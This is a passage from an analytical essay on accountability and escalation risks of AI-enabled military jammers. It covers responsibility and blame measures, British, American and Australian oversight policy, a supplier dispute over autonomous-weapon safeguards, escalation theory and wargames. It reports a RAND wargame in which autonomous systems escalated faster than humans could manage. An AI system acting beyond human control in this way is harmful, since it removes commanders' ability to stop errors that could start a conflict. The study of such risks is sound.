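An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, illustrates the difficulty with a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article finds no published Australian doctrine that sets the standard for this decision. It proposes five questions for the legal officer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. For a jammer that acts ten times a second, the commander would have to settle such questions when approving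 the mission.

### Measuring responsibility

Two computer scientists have given responsibility an exact definition. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the ordinary idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This fails when causes back each other up. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference. They therefore count how many other things would have had to change before it did:

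degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. An agent who was not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters scores 1.

In the airport accident, the filter failed and the operator was slow. Either a working filter or a faster operator would have been enough to keep the passenger unhurt, with no other change needed, so k is 0 and the filter and operator each score 1. A filter cannot be held accountable, so its score is a reason to examine the role of whoever built and maintained it.

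Suppose instead that two bases jam the airport's signal at the same moment, and that either jammer is strong enough alone. Switching one off restores the signal only if the other is off too, so k is 1 for each jammer and each scores 1/2.

The scores need not add up to 1, and in the first case they add up to 2. A third safeguard that also failed would therefore not lower anyone else's score, so an organisation can't dilute responsibility by adding inattentive checkers. But ten jammers, each sufficient on its own, would score only 1/10 each, and a force could lower every commander's score by adding transmitters. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often rejects this kind of discount, and that a victim may be able to recover the full sum from whichever wrongdoer can pay. They also suggest giving agents weights. If jammers were weighted by power, two jammers of 900 and 100 watts,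 each sufficient on its own, would score 0.9 and 0.1.

The scores depend heavily on how the investigator models the events. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage because it focuses the dispute on which model best describes what happened. It also means that the investigator can't assign responsibility to anyone the model leaves out. For example, the filter may have failed because the spectrum manager never entered the airport's new frequency. A model containing only the filter and the operator would miss the manager, who would score 1 in a fuller model.

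*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises Chockler and Halpern's measure for ignoring how many ways an agent could have helped. Suppose that shutting down a jammer takes the safety officer's key and the key of either of two operators, and all three people fail to act. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of them 1/2. The alternative is the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the three could have stepped in and counts how often each person's key would have completed the shutdown. The safety officer's key completes it in four of the six orders and each operator's key in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These add up to 1, which makes the Shapley value better suited to dividing a bill for compensation.

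### Measuring blame

A person can cause harm without having any reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

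Now take an operator who approves jamming a signal labelled as a drone. The operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the label is right, a 6% chance that the signal is the airport's and nobody else is jamming it, and a 4% chance that it is the airport's and another base is jamming it too. The blame for disrupting the airport is

0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.08

If the signal turns out to be the airport's and nobody else was jamming it, the operator's responsibility is 1, but the blame is still 0.08.

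The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities the investigator uses. An operator who was certain that the label was right would bear no blame, which rewards overconfidence. Chockler and Halpern let the investigator use what the agent should have known instead. If the operator's training notes listed this label as wrong half the time, and no other base was jamming, the blame would be 0.5. This version is better for command decisions, since a commander could otherwise escape blame by staying ignorant.

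In these terms, a responsibility gap is a case where several people score 1 for responsibility and close to 0 for blame. The field-learning jammer makes such cases more likely because nobody has good estimates of how probable each outcome is when the model changed last night. But an officer who knows the new model is untested has reason to assume a higher chance of error, and so takes on more blame by using it.

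Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the measure leaves out intentions and alternatives. An officer who jams to protect 50 people from an attack gets the same 0.08 as one who jams out of curiosity. The measure can help an inquiry establish whose actions mattered and what they knew, but people still have to judge whether the risk was worth taking.

### Named roles in Britain and the United States

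Armed forces try to prevent gaps in responsibility by naming people in advance. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), extends responsibility beyond the operator. Those who govern a project must name someone responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Each major defence organisation must also have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all had appointed one by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Executive boards send one of the ministry's top officials a yearly statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence.

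The most useful requirement for a jammer is an analysis of which tasks fall to people and which to the AI, to make sure that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. An honest analysis would expose a plan that holds the operator responsible for transmissions no one has time to stop. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Naming a responsible person doesn't prevent this unless that person also has the authority and time to act.

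The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit comes from its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes a matrix that shows who is responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed for each task. When the jammer's list of protected frequencies is updated, for example, the spectrum manager might do the work with the supplier's help, and the base commander might answer for it. They would consult the airport and inform the operators. The toolkit also covers procedures for reporting incidents and protections for whistleblowers.

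Projects use the toolkit voluntarily, and its risk questions are not pass-or-fail criteria. Its standing is also uncertain. In January 2026 the Department of War ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with a new strategy that puts speed first. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy does not mention ethical use. Yet in July CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* was still directing staff to the toolkit. A programme office can still use the matrix, but it has less reason to expect that anyone will check.

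### The logs an investigator would need

None of these scores or roles helps much if nobody can reconstruct what happened, and jamming may leave no physical evidence. For the airport accident, investigators would need:

- a recording of the received signal, and the label and confidence the classifier gave it;
- an exact copy of the model in use at that moment, with the data it had learned from;
- the filter's status and its version of the frequency list;
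- what the operator's screen showed, and when the operator pressed stop;
- an independent measurement of what the antenna transmitted;
- the orders in force and the name of the person who approved them.

The clocks on the operator's console and the transmitter have to agree closely, because a one-second difference could lead investigators to place the stop order up to ten actions too early or too late. Storage is manageable. A one-second recording of a band 20 MHz wide takes roughly 80 megabytes, so 200 signals a day would fill about 16 gigabytes.

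Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, make a similar proposal for targeting software. They want a named individual to be accountable for each engagement, and they want forces to preserve the AI's written reasoning. A signal classifier produces no written reasoning, so for a jammer, forces have to rely on the recording and the copy of the model instead. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

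Logs also affect whether a commander can credibly claim ignorance. A commander who claims not to have been told has a weak defence if the records show that the jammer disrupted the airport three times in a month.

### The Australian dispute over traceability

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), adopted in March 2026, applies these ideas to systems that learn. It requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable, and an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for the system's "actions, outcomes and decisions". The role passes from one official to another as the system moves from purchase to service, and each handover must be documented, but accountability cannot be transferred to the technology.

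Two months later, *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), an opinion article in The Strategist, warned that the standard could keep modern jammers out of the force. It argued that a cognitive EW system that learns in the field can't meet the standard, since even the leading AI developers can't trace an output through billions of parameters. It also argued that officials who must answer personally for behaviour they can't predict will sensibly refuse to field such a system. The article proposed judging officials on the rigour of testing and the way they organised human supervision, much as armies judge soldiers on whether their conduct was reasonable. The author's company works on cognitive EW and stands to gain if Australia relaxes the rule, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to reject it.

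Whether a field-learning jammer can be "traceable" depends on what the word means. If it means explaining in human terms why the network chose a label, the author is right that nobody can reliably do this. If it means showing which input produced which output in which version of the model, the jammer can comply. Engineers save a copy of the model before each update and record the signals. After an accident, they load the copy that was in use, replay the signal and check whether the same label appears. The number of parameters makes little difference to this procedure. The policy's wording allows either meaning, although the requirement appears under the heading "Explainable", which gives the author's reading some support.

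British policy offers more support because it is close to what the author wants. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on testing to understand the overall risk.

But a measured error rate is no longer valid once the model changes, and the article describes systems whose models change by the hour. Judging officials on testing would therefore help those who deploy the supervised version, or one that engineers update in batches. For the version that learns in the field, officials would have to show that they had tested fixed limits on what the model may do.

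The comparison with soldiers is only partly convincing. A soldier who makes a mistake can explain it, and can be punished if it was unreasonable. A jammer can do neither, so the standard of reasonable conduct has to apply to the people who chose, tested and supervised it. Australian policy may already allow for this, as the author partly recognises, because it requires people to mitigate only the harm they can reasonably anticipate. Being accountable for an outcome can also mean having to explain it rather than deserving blame for it. The policy does not specify what happens to an official who acted reasonably, so the worry that officials will be too cautious is plausible, but a sentence of clarification would address it better than an exemption.

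Two of the article's other points are weaker. The article objects that a jammer with reversible effects faces the same acquisition rules as an autonomous weapon that kills. But the policy already calls for controls in proportion to the likely consequences, and jamming an aircraft may have irreversible effects. The article also contrasts Australia with the US Army, which in February 2026 replaced detailed EW specifications with a broad statement of need. That change doesn't settle who is responsible when the product fails, because it concerns how the Army describes what it wants to buy.

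The article is more persuasive about the danger of delay. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten drone operators put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. This is a good reason to field counter-drone jammers soon, but it doesn't show that the jammers have to learn unsupervised. Australia could reasonably let an Accountable Officer sign for a tested model and fixed limits on its learning, with recordings that allow replay. It could then judge the officer on whether those limits were sensible and enforced.

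### What the supplier answers for

Suppliers often know a system's weaknesses better than anyone in the armed forces. JSP 936 requires suppliers to demonstrate their competence and requires projects to document where the training data came from. It also recommends contracts that give the ministry access to data and algorithms throughout a system's life. Without that access, investigators might be unable to find out why a classifier failed.

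A supplier may also want to restrict what the customer does. In its January strategy, the Pentagon ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. According to the account in The Cove, an executive order ended the company's federal contract on 27 February, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic an emergency stay on 8 April.

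The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. But a product can be unreliable for a lawful use, and a company that knows this has a professional duty to object. An "any lawful use" clause settles what the customer may do with the model, but not who is to blame if it fails. If a supplier warns that its classifier is unsafe near airports and the customer uses it there anyway, the customer bears more of the blame because it knew the risk. A supplier that knew of the risk and did not warn the customer would have little excuse.

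American law already gives manufacturers a reason to issue such warnings. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a maker of military equipment can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed dangers known to it but not to the government. A jammer might not satisfy the first two conditions if the government bought it against a broad statement of need and its model updates itself after delivery. Companies that favour looser specifications could therefore take on more of the legal risk.

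## Analysing how jamming could escalate a crisis

A neighbouring state whose radar has just filled with noise may have minutes to decide what is happening, without access to the jammer's logs, whereas an inquiry into who was responsible for an accident can take months. An assessor can use theories of escalation to work out what to find out about the neighbour before anyone switches the jammer on, although these theories don't supply the probability of war that was missing from the risk matrix.

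### Herman Kahn's ladder

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out the best-known model of escalation, a ladder of 44 rungs, in *On Escalation* (1965). The ladder runs from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to uncontrolled nuclear war at the top. An assessor using it would write down which rung the two states are on, which rung the jamming belongs to, and which rungs might follow.

Using the example jammer could fall on at least three rungs of the ladder, as described in Baloogan Campaign's unofficial transcription, *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. Rung 7 is hostile behaviour within the limits of international law, which might cover brief interference with a radio across the border. Rung 8 includes more or less illegal acts that harass or confuse an opponent, some of them through unattributed channels. Rung 24 covers manoeuvres that shift the balance of power by making the opponent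 more vulnerable to attack, as blinding a warning radar would. Kahn placed it above rung 21, the first unmistakably deliberate use of a nuclear weapon. The base might therefore regard a transmission as a nuisance while the neighbour regarded it as one of the gravest acts short of all-out war.

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* criticises Kahn's escalation ladder because opponents often disagree about which of two acts is worse, so the rungs have no fixed order. It also argues that the ladder makes every step up look deliberate, whereas states can escalate by accident. The study instead compares escalation to a climber picking a way down a treacherous slope. Kahn claimed less for the ladder than his critics sometimes suggest. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he calls it a "methodological device" and denies that any path from a small crisis to all-out war is inevitable.

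Experts seem to agree roughly on which acts are more escalatory. *Evaluating Escalation* surveyed foreign-policy experts in several countries and found that they ranked acts higher the more visible and physically present they were. Jamming should therefore rank low, since it involves no troop movements and nothing that can be photographed, and this may lead a commander to think of it as mild. But a general ranking can't predict how a particular government will react to the jamming of a radar it relies on to warn of nuclear attack.

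### Schelling on thresholds and shared risk

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling tried to explain why wars stay limited. He argued that enemies who can't negotiate may still keep to limits that both can recognise, such as a border or the non-use of nuclear weapons. Simple limits work better. "No jamming across the border" is easier to recognise than "only weak jamming across the border", because the two sides would disagree about what counts as weak. An assessor following Schelling would list the limits that the jammer could cross and note whether the neighbour would notice.

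He also analysed brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately creates a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, hoping that the opponent will back down first. A jammer that transmits on its own near a tense border creates some of this risk even if nobody wants it. Suppose each incident had a 1% chance of leading to fighting. After ten incidents the chance would be

1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096, or nearly 10%.

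The assessor should write down whether the government intends to put this kind of pressure on the neighbour. If it does, political leaders should make that decision. If it doesn't, the risk is purely a downside to weigh against the protection from drones.

### Posen, RAND and thresholds that nobody can see

*Dangerous Thresholds* summarises Barry Posen's argument that, in a hypothetical European war, Soviet leaders who had lost their early warning might have used nuclear weapons because they feared they would soon be helpless. An assessor following Posen would first list every sensor the jammer could reach and what the neighbour uses it for, and only then consider the base's intentions.

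That list will have gaps because states hide their weak points. For example, no Soviet leader could have warned in public, as an American political scientist could, that a conventional war might leave the Soviet Union open to a nuclear first strike.

RAND's method is to identify the threshold an act might cross and the mechanism of escalation, which may be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. The Korean War shows how hard it is to locate a threshold. China entered the war in late 1950 as United Nations forces drove north. Historians long assumed that their approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked China to intervene. Research in Chinese records later suggested that the threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south, which had divided the two Koreas. The assessor should therefore record the evidence for each supposed threshold and at least one other place where it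 might lie.

Analysts sometimes can't identify a government's threshold for escalation because the government hasn't settled on one yet. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, governments often don't know how they will react to a new kind of act until it happens, and American analysts can't predict with certainty how the United States would respond to the destruction of its own satellites.

### When jamming looks like the start of a strike

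Attackers often jam or destroy air-defence radars shortly before their aircraft arrive, so a radar crew has good reason to treat jamming as a warning. During a tense week, a mistake by the supervised jammer might develop like this:

1. The jammer mistakes the neighbour's air-defence radar for a drone's control link and jams it.
2. The radar crew reports noise from the direction of the base, and can't tell whether aircraft are behind it.
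3. The neighbour's commander alerts missile batteries and switches on reserve radars.
4. The base detects the new radars and suspects that the neighbour is preparing to attack.
5. The base raises its own alert, which seems to confirm what the neighbour feared.

Every step after the first is a sensible precaution. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational players could be trapped this way, with each side's fear multiplying the other's.

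Parts of this route have precedents. Serb leaders misread NATO's wider air-defence suppression in 1995, although a war was already under way. Warning systems also raise false alarms without enemy action. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) counts six at NORAD, the US–Canadian air-defence command, between 1978 and 1980, none of which led to an attack. Mistaken jamming is not known to have started a war, so the move from mutual alerts to fighting is conjecture.

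### Sensors that serve conventional and nuclear forces

The same mistake would be more dangerous if the radar also fed a nuclear warning system. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) describes how nuclear command systems have become entangled with conventional war, with some radars, satellites and communication links serving both nuclear and conventional forces. In what Acton calls an "incidental attack", an enemy attacks one of them to win a conventional battle and also weakens the nuclear command system, perhaps without meaning to.

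He gives four reasons why the danger is growing between the United States and both Russia and China. Non-nuclear weapons are getting better at reaching these assets. Nuclear command relies more on shared equipment. The United States has cut back on spare systems to save money. And all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the other side's command and warning systems.

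Acton discusses anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons and precision munitions, but not jamming. The argument can reasonably be extended to jamming, because a jammed radar, like a bombed one, gives no warning while the jamming lasts. In the example, escalation by this route would begin when the jammer blinds a border radar that also sends data to a national warning centre. If the neighbour plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them, its leaders may worry that they are about to lose the chance. Acton sees this danger for China, which appeared in 2019 to be considering such a policy.

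A border radar 20 km from the jammer is more likely to be an ordinary air-defence set than to have this second role. According to Acton, large early-warning radars in Russia and China generally couldn't detect the non-nuclear weapons that the United States then had, so they had little part in conventional defence. On the American side, only the radar at Fylingdales in England was likely to matter much for defence against non-nuclear missiles. But Acton expected more warning radars to acquire a double role as conventional missiles gained range, and an outsider can't see where a radar sends its data. If intelligence staff don't know, the assessor should write "unknown" and treat the radar as shared.

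Shared sensors exist, but whether an attack on one would cause nuclear escalation is conjecture. Acton's simplest remedy is to make armed forces more aware of the problem and put a senior official in charge of it. That official could be the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who already takes part in both senior reviews under Directive 3000.09.

### Blaming the wrong party

The neighbour may also be right that somebody is jamming its radar but wrong about who. A direction-finding station measures a bearing, and an error of 2 degrees is about 700 metres at a distance of 20 km, so the station might not be able to tell the base's jammer from a transmitter in the next village. A militia or a third state that wanted the two sides to fight could exploit this. Schelling was already worried about "mischief-inspired" attack in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960).

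In this case the neighbour complains, the base truthfully denies jamming anything, and the neighbour doesn't believe it. The neighbour learns little from the denial because a guilty base would deny it too. If the neighbour then jams the base in return, the base sees this as an unprovoked attack.

Misattribution has the clearest precedent of these routes to escalation. In May 1967 a solar storm disrupted American early-warning radars in the far north. Officers suspected Soviet jamming, and the US Air Force prepared aircraft for launch before its solar forecasters explained the cause. Attribution can be difficult even within one government, as the dispute over the false collision warnings near Washington showed. Armed retaliation against the wrong party for jamming is still hypothetical.

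### Adaptive systems that react to each other

A modern jammer can detect a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, so some radars change frequency several times within a single pulse. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu et al., 2026) simulates a radar that learns which changes work. In one example, the radar divides a pulse into four parts and sends them on channels at 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz from a reference frequency. The jammer transmits on 6, 6, 14 and 14, so it hits the first and third parts. The radar measures the disruption and becomes more likely to choose sequences that have been disrupted less.

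The team proved a limit on how much more the radar loses while it learns than it would have lost with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Over N pulses, the limit on this total extra loss grows roughly with √N. The limit on the average extra loss per pulse therefore shrinks roughly with 1/√N, and is ten times lower after 10,000 pulses than after 100. A radar sending 1,000 pulses a second would send 5,000 in the five seconds the operator needs to stop the example jammer.

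Suppose the neighbour has a radar like this and the example jammer jams it by mistake. The radar changes frequencies to avoid the jamming. The jammer's classifier identifies the changing signal as a new, evasive threat, and the jammer covers more of the band. The radar spreads out further, perhaps onto frequencies that other equipment uses. Within seconds, each crew sees an opponent who appears to be widening an attack, although nobody on either side has decided to do so. The field-learning version might also store the radar as a target and jam it again the next day.

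So far the contest has affected only radio signals. It becomes much more dangerous if other systems act on its results, for example if a label of "hostile jamming" automatically raises the alert level of missile batteries. Vuletić (2026) argues in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* that tightly connected systems spread local errors this way. A doubtful classification appears on a shared display, and other commands treat it as fact before anyone checks it. The article is theoretical and offers no data.

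There is no public record of two adaptive EW systems driving each other into a wider conflict, so this route to escalation is almost entirely conjecture, even though engineers are building the parts. The closest real event happened on 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of about 9% in a leading American share index, which recovered most of the loss within minutes. The comparison is limited because nobody can cancel a missile launch, whereas stock exchanges can suspend trading and cancel bad trades.

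### How alarmed should the neighbour be?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the first of these dangers easier to examine. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 5% chance of an imminent attack. It expects somebody to jam its radar with probability 0.5 if an attack is coming, and with probability 0.05 if not. When the jamming begins, its estimate becomes

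(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.025 ÷ 0.0725 = 0.34.

The estimate rises from 5% to 34% because jamming is ten times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the neighbour knows that accidental jamming is common, with probability 0.25, the same event means much less:

0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 0.025 ÷ 0.2625 = 0.10.

The result also depends heavily on how tense relations were beforehand:

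| Estimate before the jamming | After it, if accidents are rare (0.05) | After it, if accidents are common (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a quiet year) | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% (the example) | 34% | 10% |
| 20% (a serious crisis) | 71% | 33% |

A mistake that hardly matters when tensions are low could be very dangerous in a crisis, when a base is also most likely to let its jammer operate without human control.

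The base should help the neighbour recognise accidents, which is one purpose of notification agreements, rather than get the neighbour used to them by causing more. A real attacker could hide behind the accidents. If the neighbour expected this, and raised the probability it assigned to jamming before an attack from 0.5 to 0.9, its estimate of the chance of an attack would be 16% instead of 10%.

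The model also leaves out a good deal. It gives an estimate but not a decision. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, points out that, for a given amount of spending, a warning system that misses fewer attacks will usually raise more false alarms. The choice between these errors depends on what each would cost. Let F be the harm from striking first because of a false alarm, and M the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real. Striking first then has the lower expected cost only if the probability of attack is above

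F ÷ (F + M).

If waiting would be twice as harmful as a needless war, the threshold is one third, so the neighbour would strike at a 34% chance of attack and hold back at 10%. Waiting would do less harm if the neighbour's forces could survive a first blow. If waiting were half as harmful as a needless war, the threshold would rise to two thirds. Schelling argues, in extracts published by Isegoria, that a state whose forces are secure enough can risk doubting an alarm.

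The formula also treats jamming purely as evidence, but jamming removes evidence too, because the radar can no longer show that the sky is empty. If the neighbour's software treated just two repeated transmissions as independent evidence, its estimate would jump to 84%, even though both came from the same error. The model also omits the neighbour's guess about what the base fears, which was the subject of Schelling's 1958 paper.

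### The case that jamming is restrained

States have tolerated a great deal of jamming, which suggests that it does not easily lead to war. The Soviet Union jammed Western radio broadcasts for much of the Cold War. North Korea has repeatedly jammed satellite navigation in South Korea since 2010, and South Korea has responded with protests rather than force. Airline crews now report false navigation signals hundreds of times a day.

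Governments have good reasons to tolerate jamming. It stops when the transmitter does, so a government that waits can often see that no attack has followed. It usually kills no one, so leaders don't face public demands for revenge. It can also replace more destructive weapons. Without a jammer, the base might fire at drones with guns or missiles, and some of the shells or debris could land across the border. In a war, jamming a radar spares the crew that a bomb would kill.

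The wider theory of entanglement also has critics. Kroenig and Massa's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* argues that the theory's "use it or lose it" logic is false, and that states have often used systems with both conventional and nuclear roles without causing a nuclear war. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* similarly points out that the major powers have used such systems, and threatened to use them, for decades.

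This is strong evidence that a brief jamming incident in ordinary times is very unlikely to start a war, but weaker evidence about the example jammer's worst case. The long-running campaigns mostly affected broadcasts and civil navigation, not radars that warn of attack. The record of dual-role systems mainly concerns states using their own weapons, not blinding someone else's sensors. NSI also finds that the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems, including early-warning systems, has increased significantly since the Cold War, so part of the reassuring record comes from a time when these systems were less mixed.

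The argument that jamming lowers risk by replacing lethal force depends on how often a unit would otherwise have fired. Because jamming seems harmless, a unit may jam far more freely than it would fire. If it jams 50 times for every shot it would have fired, the total risk falls only when each use of jamming is less than a fiftieth as dangerous as a shot.

### An escalation worksheet

The worksheet below combines these questions. Its first row draws on *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations* (Jones, 1980), which locates a confrontation by its participants, place, superpower involvement, declared policies, weapons and targets. The answers are for the supervised jammer's most worrying mistake. An assessor would fill in a separate sheet for each route.

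| Entry | Answer for the example jammer | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the confrontation | Tense peace; two states and their allies; no weapons in use except against drones | Policy staff |
| Sensors within reach | One air-defence radar; link to nuclear warning unknown, so treat as shared | Intelligence staff |
| View from the other side | Sudden noise from the direction of the base, with no notice | Radar engineers and regional specialists |
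| Threshold it may cross | First jamming of a military radar; alternatively, first jamming of any signal across the border | Regional specialists |
| Mechanism | Accidental, because nobody intended to jam the radar | Assessor |
| Likely responses | Neighbour alerts its missile batteries; base sees this and raises its own alert | Regional specialists and the base commander |
| Time available | Operator needs 5 seconds to stop the jammer; neighbour's decision time unknown | Operators and intelligence staff |
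| Proof of an accident | Signal recording, model copy and stop order; nobody yet has authority to share them | Base commander and diplomats |
| Alternative to jamming | Gunfire at drones, with some risk of debris across the border | Base commander |
| Strength of evidence | Misreading of an attack: precedent. Link to nuclear warning: inference. War: conjecture | Assessor |
| When to fill it in again | Relations worsen, the neighbour moves a radar, or the jammer's model changes | Named official |

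The sheet needs a rule about what happens once it is filled in, or it will be filed and ignored. A reasonable rule is that if the sensor may be shared and the neighbour's decision time is short or unknown, the programme can't accept the risk alone, and an official responsible for policy towards the neighbour must also sign.

Adding a column of probabilities and multiplying them would not give a reliable estimate of the risk of war. Suppose war required four steps, and experts agreed that each had a probability between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the low figures gives one in 100 million, and multiplying the high ones gives one in 10,000. The estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of 10,000, even if the experts were right about every range and had missed no other route to war.

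Better data are unlikely soon, since no known war began with mistaken jamming. The neighbour keeps its thresholds secret and may not have decided what they are. It can also change its behaviour after each incident, and so can a jammer that learns. A 2016 RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia drew fault trees for three ways such a war could start, and found that the US government had no consistently used method for assessing the risk. Kahn had reached much the same view half a century earlier, writing that "no one really knows what the probability is that things will go wrong".

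Numbers are still useful for comparisons. Nobody can verify the 34% or the 10% in the Bayesian example, but all else being equal, a neighbour with more reason to expect accidents will always draw a less alarming conclusion from the same noise. The assessor can use that result to choose between two ways of running the jammer without knowing how likely a war is under either.

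## Testing escalation in wargames and simulations

Wargames let assessors watch how people react to jamming, even when they can't measure the chance of war. Players act as commanders or governments in an invented conflict, and each decision changes the situation that the others face. An opponent may also think of things that a player has not. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong recalls Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

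A game can reveal a route to escalation that nobody had considered. It can't show how probable that route is, partly because players know that nobody will really die. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that games give players an unrealistic bias towards action. Games can also show whether one version of a jammer provokes a stronger reaction than another, but only if the organisers run many games that differ in just that respect and assign players at random, which few published games come close to doing.

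### Human games on AI and autonomy

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed, and in the game they did. According to Wong, the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. She had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but it became "a different game" after the first human deaths.

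The wargame shows that players can lose control of fast systems, but it had no comparison group without autonomy, so it doesn't show that slower systems would have been safer. Players also switched their systems to more or less autonomous settings to signal resolve. That would work badly with a jammer, because a neighbour can't see whether an operator is approving the jammer's transmissions.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, ran a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and intelligence services. The rival's scripted moves worsened the crisis in each of three rounds. In the second round, missile strikes came with jamming and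 GPS outages, and in the third the rival hit early-warning radars.

Players chose responses from a menu of 24 and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6. The groups did not differ significantly in their first responses, in the parts of the rival's network they attacked or in their estimates of nuclear risk. But in the last round, players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose stronger conventional attacks.

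The experiment can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI poses no risks on its own. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment could test the effect of knowledge about the AI but not the effect of its presence. With about 15 players in each group, the study was likely to detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their room, so their choices were not independent. The one statistically significant difference could be a false positive. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if there were no real differences, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still give at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

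In the discussions, some players worried that if they cut the rival's communications, its AI would work from outdated information and give its leaders worse advice. Jamming could have the same effect.

### The workshop that preferred jamming

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a workshop with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist on an attack by large numbers of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, reports that participating policy experts and scholars ranked seven responses by how escalatory they seemed. Diplomacy and EW tended to come first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. Participants saw economic sanctions as a later option. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics the most escalatory response,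 and unacceptable over NATO territory.

The result supports jamming drones, but less strongly than it first appears. The ranking seems to mix how escalatory a response is with how soon NATO would use it, since few people would call sanctions more escalatory than a missile strike. The workshop was also a structured discussion with no opposing team, so nobody had to decide how to respond to the jamming. Finally, the participants were responding to a lethal attack, which makes jamming look mild, whereas the example jammer's most worrying mistake happens in peacetime and affects a radar that is not involved in any attack.

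Participants agreed that using AI does not in itself make an attack more escalatory. They thought the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties matter more, although AI's speed and opacity can raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. The RAND game also suggested that casualties matter, as did wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, cited by Kunertova, in which attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. These findings are reassuring about most jamming, which injures nobody, but much less so when the target is a warning radar.

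### The first experiments with language models

Wargames with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have turned to large language models, AI systems that generate text. A more direct reason is that armed forces are starting to use these models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US project to have language models draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames.

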